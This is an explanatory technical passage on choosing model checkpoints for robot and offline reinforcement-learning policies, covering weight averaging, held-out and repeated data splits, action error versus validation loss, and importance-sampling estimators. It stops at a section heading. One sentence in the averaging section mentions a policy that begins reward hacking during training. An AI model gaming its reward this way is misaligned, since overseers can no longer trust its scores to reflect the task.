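Neighbouring policies sometimes behave differently even when their losses are almost equal. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* with *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to predict an expert's action in each recorded situation. Their main test used a simulated walking robot, and they deliberately made the learning problem easy. The expert was a trained network that always took the same action in the same situation, and the imitator had 1,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. The loss on held-out demonstrations fell smoothly, but the return varied widely between checkpoints, even between consecutive training updates.

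The loss measures one-step errors in situations that the expert reached. In a rollout, an error also changes the next situation, which affects later actions. Suppose a small imbalance grows by 1% per step under one checkpoint and shrinks by 1% per step under an adjacent checkpoint. The two checkpoints make almost identical predictions at any single step, but after 1,000 steps the imbalance has grown by a factor of about 21,000 under the first and nearly disappeared under the second.

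Block and colleagues prove that the gap can be this large. In their example, an imitator's error is at most $\delta$ times the distance from a balanced state, and an episode lasts $H$ steps. Ignoring constant factors, the loss is then at most $H\delta^2$, but the worst such imitator loses at least

$$H\,\big(e^{H\delta}-1\big)$$

in return, which grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

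Training noise largely determines whether a checkpoint is stable. Each update uses a small random batch of data, so the weights keep jittering around a good solution. In tests of 278 variations of the training setup, changing the network's size or type did not stop the swings between stable and unstable checkpoints, and neither did standard methods against overfitting or an unlimited supply of fresh demonstrations. Larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate reduced the swings but made training much slower.

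The effect was milder for some other simulated bodies, including a humanoid, and did no harm in an independent check on a simulated quadcopter. The researchers also trained language models with 270 million parameters on simple children's stories. With greedy decoding, checkpoints one update apart sometimes continued the same story differently. For example, two characters fought over a ball in one version and shared it in another. This experiment measured how much the texts differed, not how good they were, so it is weaker evidence that choosing the wrong neighbouring checkpoint does harm.

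### Averaging the weights

If the weights jitter around a good solution, their average should be closer to it than most single checkpoints are. An *exponential moving average* (EMA) is a second copy of the weights, $\tilde\theta$, which moves a small step towards the current weights $\theta$ after each update:

$$\tilde{\theta}^{(t+1)}=(1-\gamma)\,\tilde{\theta}^{(t)}+\gamma\,\theta^{(t+1)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.005$, the copy mostly reflects the last few hundred updates. A team can also average several checkpoints after training if it saved them close enough together.

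In a one-parameter example from the same paper, the loss rises smoothly on either side of the best value, but the return drops sharply once the parameter is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away. If the learning rate is too large compared with $\varepsilon$, the final checkpoint loses at least half the size of that drop on average, while a slow enough moving average loses very little. In the control experiments, EMA reduced the swings in every setup and never lowered performance.

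Later tests have mostly measured validation or benchmark scores, and the gains are smaller. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) compared averaged and ordinary weights on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Averaged weights reached a target score in 78% as many training steps, but were only slightly, though consistently, better at the end of a full run. Averaging over about 1% of the run worked best. Much of the advantage disappears late in training because a falling learning rate removes some of the same noise.

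*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the same pattern in a language model trained on 25 trillion tokens. Averaging checkpoints helped while the learning rate was constant, but the benefit shrank as the rate fell. The comparison is biased towards averaging because the developers compared the best of three averages with a single checkpoint each time. They still chose an average as their final base model.

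Other developers have had mixed results. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging the last six checkpoints, spaced 25 updates apart, produced a stronger model than any of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 averages with the single checkpoint its developers had already selected. Averaging brought some gains but also small losses in English, and the averages were not clearly better overall. *MaP* (2025) found that averaging four to eight checkpoints made benchmark scores steadier over a run, which makes checkpoints easier to compare even if the final model is no better.

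Evidence from systems that act over many steps is scarcer. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) reports that averaging checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run gave a stronger and steadier agent. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports that a real robot arm succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts with averaged weights and 8 of 20 with final weights, but these are too few attempts to show a difference.

Averaging checkpoint weights takes little compute, so averaged versions are worth including when a policy will act over long episodes. Each average is a new policy and needs its own score. Including an average for each checkpoint doubles the number of candidates unless the averages replace the originals. The averaging window should not span a sudden change in behaviour. An average taken across the start of reward hacking, for example, would include weights from the reward-hacking policy.

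### Setting data aside

Tang and Wiens (2021) describe the basic procedure in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* and test it on simulated sepsis treatment. The evaluator divides the records into two parts, trains the candidates on one, scores them on the other and selects the candidate with the highest score. If the candidates differ only in how long they were trained, this is checkpoint selection.

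Every split should keep whole episodes together. A robot's camera may record 30 images a second, so a random split of single images would put near-copies on both sides. A checkpoint that had memorised its training images would then look better than it is. Likewise, all of one patient's records should stay on the same side, as should all reworded versions of one mathematics question. If the policy will be used in new hospitals, holding out whole hospitals is better.

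Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, used 225 demonstrations of a robot arm picking up a ball, recorded in nine batches with slightly different lighting. Cowling kept 25 demonstrations, drawn from all nine batches, out of training. The scoring program will not run if any of those 25 appears in a model's training set.

The highest score tends to overstate the selected checkpoint's value, so a fair estimate requires a third dataset that the team used for neither training nor selection.

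### Repeated splits for small datasets

With little data, the result can depend heavily on which episodes are used for training and which for scoring. Suppose only three episodes in a large hospital dataset show a treatment plan that works very well. A random half-and-half split puts all three on the same side 25% of the time. Then either the training data has no example of the plan, or the scoring data has none and can't be used to show that the plan works. With an 80/20 split, this happens 52% of the time.

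Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, address this by repeating the split. Their method chooses a training recipe, meaning a learning algorithm together with its settings:

1. List the recipes to compare.
2. Divide the episodes at random into two equal halves.
3. Train a policy with each recipe on one half, and estimate its value on the other half by off-policy evaluation.
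4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random splits, usually five in total.
5. Average each recipe's estimates and take the recipe with the highest average.
6. Train a new policy with that recipe on all the data, and deploy it.

In the three-episode example, the chance that all five splits go wrong is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Nie and colleagues prove this point more generally by constructing a problem in which a single split has a substantial chance of choosing a poor recipe, while the average over many splits almost certainly finds the best one.

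They tested the method on simulated sepsis treatment, a simulated mathematics tutor based on data from about 200 pupils, robot manipulation from human demonstrations, and a simulated hopping robot. The main alternative was cross-validation, which divides the data into equal parts (*folds*) and holds out each in turn. The table shows the true average return of the final policies.

| Task | 2-fold cross-validation | 5-fold cross-validation | 2 random splits | 5 random splits | Optimal policy |
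|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot: lifting a can | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Robot: transport | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper, random data | 325.37 | 325.37 | 324.92 | 325.37 | 325.37 |
| Hopper, medium data | 1227.81 | 1304.53 | 1296.87 | 1304.54 | 1392.93 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 2530.04 | 2530.04 | 3481.34 | 3657.80 | 3657.80 |
| Sepsis, 200 patients | −10.26 | −20.32 | −13.01 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
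| Sepsis, partly hidden state, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 2.40 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Mathematics tutor, 200 pupils | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.43 |

Five random splits came first or tied for first on every task, although the lead was tiny on several. Five-fold cross-validation also trains each recipe five times, but it scores each policy on only 20% of the data, which may be too little for off-policy evaluation. With 200 patients, the gap to the optimal policy was still large. In a separate sepsis test with up to 5,000 patients, repeated splitting kept only a small lead over a single split once the dataset was large.

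The cost is considerable. The largest comparison had 540 recipes, and training each of them on five splits takes 2,700 runs.

The method also does not choose among checkpoints that already exist. An evaluator could treat "stop at step 4,000" as part of a recipe, but step 4,000 of the new run would be a new, unscored policy. The instability that Block and colleagues found makes this a concern for policies that act over long episodes. Someone with a finished set of checkpoints can instead resample the held-out episodes many times and see how often the top-scoring checkpoint changes. This measures uncertainty in the scores, but not what a different training set would have produced.

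### Checking what the data cover

Off-policy evaluation by reweighting requires the probability that the behaviour policy would take each logged action. If the system didn't record these probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate them, and Tang and Wiens give two ways. When situations fall into a limited number of types, the evaluator can calculate how often each action was taken in each type. For example, if doctors gave a drug in 30 of 40 similar cases, the estimated probability is 0.75. Otherwise, the evaluator trains a classifier to predict the logged action from the situation. Both estimates are unreliable for rare situations.

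Next, the evaluator can run each checkpoint on the held-out situations, without carrying out its actions, and count how often it picks an action that the logs rarely or never contain in similar situations. Small disagreements add up over an episode. If a checkpoint always takes the same action in a given situation, agrees with the log on 90% of steps, and its disagreements are independent, it agrees throughout a 20-step episode only about 12% of the time. Simple reweighting would then use only about 120 of 1,000 logged episodes, and probably none if the episodes were 100 steps long. The *effective sample size* makes this check more precise.

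This test cannot detect situations that only the candidate would reach. The most common failure in Cowling's study was that the arm never left its rest position, and no demonstration contained this because the demonstrator always moved. People who know the task should therefore list the situations a failing policy could get into and check whether the data contain them.

Counting episodes by group shows other gaps. Patient data might be grouped by age, diagnosis and hospital, and language model data by language and type of request. In a robot study, lighting and object position matter. Cowling recorded the demonstrations at roughly 500 lux but tested the robot in dimmer light, at 117 to 394 lux.

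Groups with few examples need their own scores, because an average over all held-out data can hide poor results on them. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, found that part of the held-out loss of robot policies rose late in training, and that it rose most in situations with few similar training examples. If the data contain no examples of a group, the team can collect some or avoid using the new policy for that group.

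### What to write down before seeing scores

The selection rule should be specific enough that two people using it would choose the same checkpoint. *Robotic Optical Coherence Tomography-Guided Geometric Modeling of Soft Tissue* (2026) gives an example for a robot that reshapes soft tissue. The researchers score EMA weights. They average the error within each held-out trajectory, then across trajectories, so that long ones do not count for more. A later checkpoint replaces the current best only if it lowers the error by more than 0.0001. They also reset the random seed for each scoring pass of their diffusion policies, so that every checkpoint is scored with the same random draws.

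The plan also needs to list the candidates, including any averaged checkpoints, and state the minimum coverage a candidate must have. Otherwise, people may be tempted to add checkpoints or lower the minimum after a disappointing result.

The *fallback policy* is what stays in use if no candidate is good enough. In a hospital this might be the doctors' current practice, and for a new robot it might mean leaving the machine switched off. The threshold for replacing the fallback is best stated relative to it, for example as a minimum improvement in estimated value together with a limit on serious errors. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a team that set target measures before each live experiment, returned to an earlier stage if no candidate met them, and delayed deployment when the results were too uncertain to rule out harm. The same rule is useful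 offline. If the data cover too little of what the candidates would do, the fallback stays in place, however high their scores are.

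## Scoring checkpoints against demonstrations

Demonstrations often come without rewards, so they give no direct estimate of a checkpoint's return. An evaluator can instead measure how closely the checkpoint imitates the expert on held-out episodes. This takes little compute and needs no robot, but a checkpoint can imitate the recorded steps closely and still fail at the task.

### Validation loss and action error

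*Validation loss* is the training objective computed on held-out episodes, and what it measures depends on the kind of policy. Cowling, whose ball-picking demonstrations were described earlier, compared four kinds. ACT predicts a short sequence of actions directly, so its loss measures error in the actions. Diffusion Policy learns to predict the noise added to a demonstrated sequence during training, and it generates actions by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models that use a related technique called *flow matching*. For the last three, the loss measures how well the network removes noise from a demonstrated sequence, averaged over all noise levels. This is only indirectly related to the actions the robot takes. Losses are also on different scales for different kinds of policy.

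*Action error* compares the actions themselves. The evaluator runs the policy on each recorded observation, as the robot would, and compares its output with what the demonstrator did next. Cowling uses the mean absolute error,

$$\text{action error}=\frac{1}{NHJ}\sum_{n,h,j}\lvert\hat a_{nhj}-a_{nhj}\rvert,$$

where $\hat a$ is the policy's action and $a$ the demonstrator's. The sum runs over all $N$ recorded moments, $H$ steps and $J$ joints (six here). $H$ is called the *horizon*, the number of steps the robot carries out before it plans again.

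An average like this doesn't show which joints are off. If one joint is off by 6 units and the other five are exact, the average error is 1, the same as if every joint were off by 1 unit. If the joint that is off controls the gripper, the robot may never pick anything up.

Action error also depends on the prediction horizon, because predictions get worse further ahead. In Cowling's study, the horizon was 100 steps for ACT, 50 for SmolVLA and π0.5, and 24 for Diffusion Policy. At 30 steps per second, ACT had to predict 3.3 seconds ahead and Diffusion Policy only 0.8, so ACT would have a higher action error even if it were equally good.

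A third difficulty is that a situation may have several correct actions. Suppose demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left (−1) half the time and on the right (+1) the other half. A policy that goes straight (0) hits the obstacle and has an absolute error of 1 every time. A policy that picks a side at random always gets past. Its error is 0 when it picks the demonstrator's side and 2 when it doesn't, so it also averages 1. With squared errors, the policy that crashes scores better, averaging 1 while the random policy averages 2.

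### Small errors in long episodes

Held-out scoring does not measure how an error in a real run changes the situations that follow. This effect is why Block and colleagues' neighbouring checkpoints could earn such different returns. Suppose an episode has 50 steps and any error makes it fail. A checkpoint that errs on 1% of steps succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time, while one that errs on 2% succeeds only 36% of the time.

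If some mistakes are recoverable, the checkpoint with the higher error rate can succeed more often. Suppose the checkpoint with the 2% error rate recovers from three quarters of its mistakes, while the one with the 1% error rate recovers from none. The first checkpoint's rate of fatal mistakes is then 0.5%, and it succeeds 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the second. Held-out demonstrations show how often each checkpoint departs from the expert, but not which departures it could recover from.

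In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies on human demonstrations of simulated tasks such as lifting a cube or hanging a tool on a frame. At regular intervals, they ran the current policy 50 times in the simulator to estimate which checkpoint was best. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or keeping the last one, gave a success rate 10% to 100% below that of the best checkpoint.

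The lower end of that range may be mostly noise, because the "best" checkpoint is the highest of 30 or 40 noisy measurements. If 40 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 50%, the highest score over 50 runs each would be about 65%, and a typical checkpoint would appear to fall 23% short of it. But noise cannot explain a drop of 100%, where the chosen checkpoint never succeeded.

Mandlekar and colleagues could not run every checkpoint on their three real-robot tasks, so they used the last one. It succeeded in 96.7% of attempts at lifting a cube, 73.3% at moving a can, and 3.3% at hanging a tool. Nobody knows whether an earlier checkpoint would have done better.

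### A test with 930 attempts on a real arm

Cowling's study, the most detailed recent evidence, compared offline scores with results on a real arm. Cowling trained the four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations, mostly with several random seeds, and ran 82 checkpoints for 930 attempts in total. Each attempt began with the arm at rest, used one of ten standard ball placements, and lasted at most 30 seconds. Cowling trained one version of Diffusion Policy on the full recordings and another on recordings trimmed to remove the idle time before the demonstrator first moved.

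The table gives rank correlations between action error and success. A good score would have a strongly negative correlation, since lower error should mean higher success. The table leaves out seven of the 82 checkpoints, mostly Diffusion Policy models with averaged weights.

| Policy | Checkpoints | Correlation | Expected from number of demonstrations alone | Among checkpoints with equal data | Attempts where the arm never started |
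|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 | 0% |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 | 47% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 | 9% |
| Diffusion Policy, full | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 | 96% |

The number of demonstrations may explain the correlations in the first column, which look encouraging, at least for ACT. More demonstrations both lower the action error and raise the success rate. ACT went from 1 success in 40 attempts with 12 demonstrations to 37 in 40 with 100. This produces a negative correlation even if the action error contains no other information. To see how large that correlation would be, Cowling simulated the attempts 5,000 times, giving each checkpoint the average success rate for its policy and number of demonstrations. The real correlations were no stronger than the simulated ones,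 so an evaluator could have predicted success about as well from the number of demonstrations alone.

The ball positions suggest that the action error falls largely because larger training sets cover the held-out situations more densely. The median distance from a held-out ball to the nearest training ball was 19 mm with 12 training demonstrations and 5 mm with 200.

Choosing among checkpoints from one run requires a score that works when the training data are the same. In that comparison, the score's correlations with success rate were small, mixed in sign, and not clearly different from zero. This is only weak evidence that the score is useless, because most checkpoints had just ten attempts, so each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points. The differences among ACT seeds on the arm were also within chance, so there was little for the score to detect.

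SmolVLA gives clearer evidence that action error can miss differences in how checkpoints behave. Its seeds differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.04). With 200 demonstrations, the arm started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of 10 attempts for the four seeds, while their action errors differed by only about 1%.

Action error was misleading for comparing different kinds of policy. With 200 demonstrations, policies with lower error tended to succeed less often; the correlation between error and success across the five rows of the table was +0.90. Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. Its short horizon partly explains this.

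SmolVLA and π0.5 had the same horizon, so comparing them is fairer. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Among attempts in which the arm started, the success rates were 71% and 73%.

Cowling also scored the policies on 12 demonstrations that all of them had trained on. Policies with higher loss on these demonstrations tended to succeed more often, with correlations between loss and success of +0.86 for ACT, +0.67 for SmolVLA and +0.51 for π0.5. A policy trained on only these 12 can fit them almost perfectly and still perform badly on the robot arm.

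### Failures that demonstrations do not contain

Demonstrations cannot contain an arm that never starts moving, and held-out scores can even be higher for a policy that fails this way. The correct action before a demonstrator moves is to hold still, so a policy that always holds still scores well on those idle moments.

Trimming the idle moments from the training data made the failure much rarer. In matched comparisons, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 attempts (5%) to 34 in 70 (49%). Yet the policies trained on trimmed data scored slightly worse on their own held-out recordings. Trimming also changed the held-out data, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they would not have led an evaluator to expect this improvement.

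For SmolVLA, action error correlated only weakly with how often the arm started (−0.18) but strongly with success among attempts that started (−0.81). Cowling takes this as evidence that held-out error works where the blind spot is absent. The number of demonstrations may explain much of the −0.81 correlation too, since it almost completely determines the action error. So the result does not show that action error could pick the better of two policies trained on the same number of demonstrations.

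Held-out recordings also cannot reveal how a policy responds to conditions absent from them, such as the dimmer light during testing. In a separate test with brighter light, Diffusion Policy trained on full recordings started in 16 of 50 attempts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light.

The same reasoning applies to recovery from mistakes. If every demonstrator grasps the ball on the first try, the data contain no examples of what to do after a missed grasp, so a checkpoint that freezes after a miss scores no worse on the held-out data.

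### When loss rises and the actions improve

To compare checkpoints within a run, Cowling scored another 700, ten from each of 70 runs. Held-out loss and action error both fell a few percent and then levelled off for ACT, but they diverged for Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA.

| Policy | Held-out loss at the end, as a multiple of its value at the first checkpoint | Largest fall in action error |
|---|---|---|
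| Diffusion Policy, full | 3.5 to 5.1 | 29% |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 2.8 to 5.3 | 18% |
| SmolVLA | 2.0 to 2.9 | 12% |

The largest falls in action error came with 200 demonstrations. With few demonstrations the action error stayed roughly level, but the loss still rose.

Cowling's explanation is that long training teaches the network to pull any noisy input strongly towards action sequences it has seen. The demonstrator's exact sequence in a held-out episode is not one of these, so at many noise levels the network makes a strong but wrong correction, and the average loss rises. However, the robot uses only the final output of the full denoising process, a sequence that resembles the training data and suits the situation better as training continues.

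In every group of Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA runs, the first checkpoint, saved a tenth of the way through training, had the lowest held-out loss. Its action error was up to 41% higher than the final checkpoint's.

Cowling ran only final checkpoints on the arm, so it is unknown whether the later checkpoints were also better there. A 2024 experiment by Barannikov, which Cowling cites, suggests that they can be. In simulation, Diffusion Policy's success improved while its validation loss rose, and ACT's success rose by more than 15% while its loss changed by only 2%. ACT's loss is a form of action error, so action error can also change little when a policy improves.

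The study also covers only one task on one arm in one laboratory. Its only author, Cowling, works at the robotics company fysical.ai and describes it as a detailed case study rather than a general law. The finding that demonstrations cannot contain an arm that never starts should hold elsewhere, because it follows from how people record them, but the correlations may differ in size.

### Comparing the states a policy reaches

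Action error does not account for the consequences of a policy's own actions. An alternative is to run each checkpoint and measure how closely the states it reaches match those in the demonstrations. This requires a simulator or existing rollouts of the candidates, which only some offline projects have.

One such measure is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement needed to turn the policy's collection of states and actions into the expert's. It depends on a sensible way to measure the distance between two states. *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning* (Chiang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) points out that geometric distance ignores what the environment allows. Two squares on opposite sides of a wall are geometrically close but may be a long walk apart. Geometric distance is also the same in both directions, although a car on a motorway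 can move 10 metres forward much more easily than 10 metres back.

Their method trains a network to judge whether one state can lead to another in a single step. A policy earns reward when it reaches states from which it could step into the expert's demonstration. To compare checkpoints, they divide the policy's total reward by the total that the expert's own demonstration earns from the same network:

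$$r_{\text{relative}}=\frac{\sum_{t}R(s_t,a_t)}{\sum_{t}R(s^e_t,a^e_t)},$$

where $e$ marks the expert's states and actions.

Dividing by the expert's total matters because the network keeps learning during the run and usually gives lower scores over time. Suppose an early version scores the policy 120 and the expert 200, and a later version scores them 90 and 100. The policy's raw total has fallen, but its relative return has risen from 0.6 to 0.9. In the experiments, the raw total often fell late in training while the true return did not, and the relative return followed the true return much better.

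The tests used five simulated bodies, each with a single expert demonstration. The table shows how much of the best checkpoint's return each selection rule lost.

| Simulated body | Behaviour cloning, lowest loss | PWIL, smallest Wasserstein distance | Their method, highest relative return |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 75% | 17% | 2% |
| Hopper | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Ant | 73% | 13% | 3% |
| Humanoid | 18% | 18% | 4% |
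| Walker2d | 45% | 45% | 3% |

These figures are not a fair comparison of the selection rules, because each rule chose among checkpoints from a different training method. Chiang and colleagues' method trained steadily and reached the expert's level on all five bodies, so its runs probably contained fewer bad checkpoints to pick by mistake. Behaviour cloning scored so low that a bad choice could not reduce its return by much. On HalfCheetah, for example, its best return averaged 211, against 15,251 for the expert. But the paper also favours the rival methods by counting their last checkpoint instead of the selected one wherever the last did better.

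A fair test would apply all three scores to the same set of checkpoints. Until someone does that, relative return is a promising score for projects that already use this training method and have a good simulator, but it doesn't help someone who has only recordings of the expert.

### Choosing a checkpoint for further training

*AWLS* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a score computed from held-out demonstrations alone. On four simulated tasks, the checkpoints selected by this score had final success rates within 1.5 percentage points of the best. However, the score selects a starting point for more training, and a checkpoint's value as a starting point is easier to predict from demonstrations than its success in deployment.

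Their policies turn an observation $o$ and random noise $z$ into a sequence of actions, $G(o,z)$, in one pass through the network. Different noise can give different actions for the same observation. After behaviour cloning, the researchers freeze this network and train a small second network to adjust the noise so that the policy produces the better actions in the demonstrations more often. They judge which actions are better using a value function trained on the same demonstrations, with a reward for completing the task.

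This only works if changing the noise still changes the action. As behaviour cloning continues, the policy tends to settle on one action per observation and ignore the noise. Tang and colleagues therefore measure each checkpoint's sensitivity,

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert G(o,z+hu)-G(o,z)\rVert}{h}\right],$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $h=0.01$ is a small step. If a step of 0.01 in the noise moves the action by 0.005, the sensitivity is 0.5. If it moves the action by 0.0001, the sensitivity is 0.01 and the second network has little to work with.

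High sensitivity alone would favour checkpoints that have learned nothing, so the rule also checks the quality of imitation:

1. For each held-out action, draw 16 samples of noise and keep the smallest squared error among the 16 resulting actions.
2. Average these errors for each checkpoint.
3. Discard every checkpoint whose average is more than 20% above the final checkpoint's.
4. Choose the remaining checkpoint with the highest sensitivity.

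Taking the smallest of 16 errors solves the problem in the obstacle example, because a policy that picks a side at random will almost certainly match the demonstrator at least once in 16 tries, while a policy that always goes straight ahead never will.

To test the rule, the researchers applied the second stage of training to every checkpoint that passed step 3. The figures are success rates, in percent, on tasks with a simulated robot hand.

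| Task | Start from the best imitator | Start from the most sensitive | Best possible start | Correlation of sensitivity with success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 79.0 | 86.0 | 87.0 | 0.78 |
| Faucet | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 0.72 |
| Toilet | 65.0 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 0.84 |
| Bucket | 32.0 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 0.16 |

On the bucket task, all the checkpoints had nearly the same sensitivity, so it could not be used to rank them, but the choice of checkpoint hardly mattered.

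The precision of these numbers is doubtful. According to the paper, each is an average over 20 episodes for each of three seeds, which would give a standard error of about 5 or 6 points. Every average would then be a multiple of 1.67, but most of the published ones are not, so it is unclear how many episodes were used. The average advantage of 8.2 points over starting from the best imitator is more persuasive than the closeness to the best possible start.

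The rule probably works because it measures a property that the next stage of training directly depends on. It does not identify the best policy to deploy without further training. Before the second stage, the chosen checkpoints succeeded 54.0% of the time on average, slightly less than the final checkpoints, which averaged 55.2%. The result therefore does not conflict with Cowling's.

### What to use demonstrations for

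An evaluator can use demonstrations to rank checkpoints that differ mainly in how well they have learned the demonstrated behaviour. This helps find checkpoints that need more training and runs in which something has gone wrong. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the evaluator should use action error, because validation loss can rank worse checkpoints above better ones. If the candidates have different horizons, the evaluator should score only the steps they share.

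Late in training, the differences in action error between checkpoints usually become too small to use. ACT's action error came within 2% of its final value after 20,000 to 40,000 of 100,000 steps, while different seeds ended 4% to 7% apart. An evaluator could reasonably drop checkpoints from before that point but would need other evidence to choose among the rest.

Scoring only the critical parts of an episode may help. For a pick-and-place task, these would be the approach and the grasp, where a small error matters more than when the arm is crossing empty space. Cowling cites a 2026 study, *Critical Interval MSE*, which found that scoring only these parts improved the score's correlation with success.

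Specific tests can also cover some known gaps. Cowling proposes showing each policy the opening images of held-out demonstrations, while the arm is still at rest, and checking whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. Nobody has shown that this test predicts how often the arm starts moving. Designing such a test also requires knowing about the failure beforehand, and Cowling learned that the arm sometimes fails to start by running the robot.

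## Reweighting logged episodes to estimate each checkpoint's return

When logged data include rewards, an evaluator can estimate a checkpoint's return directly instead of measuring how well it imitates a demonstrator. *Importance sampling* weights each logged episode by the ratio of its probability under the checkpoint to its probability under the behaviour policy, so an episode that the checkpoint would produce twice as often counts double.

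*Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* (2013) explains that people normally use importance sampling to make an estimate less noisy by choosing carefully what to sample. With logged data, the behaviour policy has already produced the sample. If that policy acted very differently from the checkpoint, the weights make the estimate much noisier.

### From episode probabilities to weights

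Suppose an episode passes through situations $s_1,\dots,s_T$ with actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$. Its probability under the checkpoint $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $p$ describes how the environment behaves. Under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$, only the action probabilities change. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel when we divide one by the other, leaving the weight

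$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

This means the evaluator doesn't need to know how patients respond to drugs or how users react to recommendations. If $G(\tau)$ is the episode's return, ignoring the discount factor for simplicity, then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,G(\tau).$$

The last sum is the average of $w\,G$ over episodes from the behaviour policy, so the evaluator can estimate it from $n$ logged episodes:

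$$\hat J_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i.$$

This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many datasets, if the action probabilities are correct and the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the checkpoint might take.

Suppose the behaviour policy picks actions A and B with probability 0.5 each, and the checkpoint picks A with probability 0.8. Each A multiplies the weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each B multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If every A earns one point and an episode has three steps, the checkpoint's true value is 2.4. Here is a log of four episodes:

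| Logged actions | Return | Weight | Weight × return | Total with per-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 3 | 4.096 | 12.288 | 8.256 |
| A, B, A | 2 | 1.024 | 2.048 | 2.624 |
| B, B, A | 1 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| B, A, B | 1 | 0.256 | 0.256 | 0.640 |

The importance sampling estimate is 14.848/4 = 3.71, which is higher than any possible return. The behaviour policy produces three As in one episode out of eight on average, but here it did so in one of four.

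### Per-step, self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

A reward at step 1 cannot depend on the action at step 3, so there is no reason to multiply it by the ratio for step 3. *Per-step importance sampling* weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point:

$$\hat J_{\text{step}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{i,t}\,r_{i,t},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}{\pi_b(a_{i,k}\mid s_{i,k})}.$$

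Per-decision importance sampling requires a record of when each reward arrived. It is still unbiased and usually has lower variance, so its estimates change less from one dataset to another. In the example, it gives 2.94. It doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, such as for a patient's survival or a correct mathematics answer.

*Self-normalised* importance sampling, also called weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

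$$\hat J_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

In the example, weighted importance sampling gives 14.848/5.632 = 2.64. It needs no extra information, and its estimate always stays within the range of the logged returns. However, it is biased. With a single logged episode, the weight cancels and every checkpoint gets the same estimate. The bias disappears as the log grows. Tang and Wiens chose this version for their sepsis experiments because it tends to be more stable.

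*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the predicted future reward after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\hat V(s)$ be its average over the checkpoint's actions. The estimate is

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat V(s_{i,1})+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{i,t}\big(r_{i,t}+\hat V(s_{i,t+1})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\big)\Big],$$

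with $\hat V=0$ after the last step. Fitted Q evaluation is one way to obtain $\hat Q$. Suppose the model wrongly predicts half a point for each A. Its own estimate of the checkpoint's value is 1.2, half the true value. The weighted corrections add half of the per-step estimate, giving 1.2 + 1.47 = 2.67. The error is half that of per-step importance sampling because the model already accounts for half of the reward.

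If the evaluator fits the model on separate data, the doubly robust estimate is unbiased when either the action probabilities or the model is correct. Its variance is low when the model is good, but large weights still magnify the model's errors. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) introduced an extension whose mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods in its tests.

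### How many episodes the log is really worth

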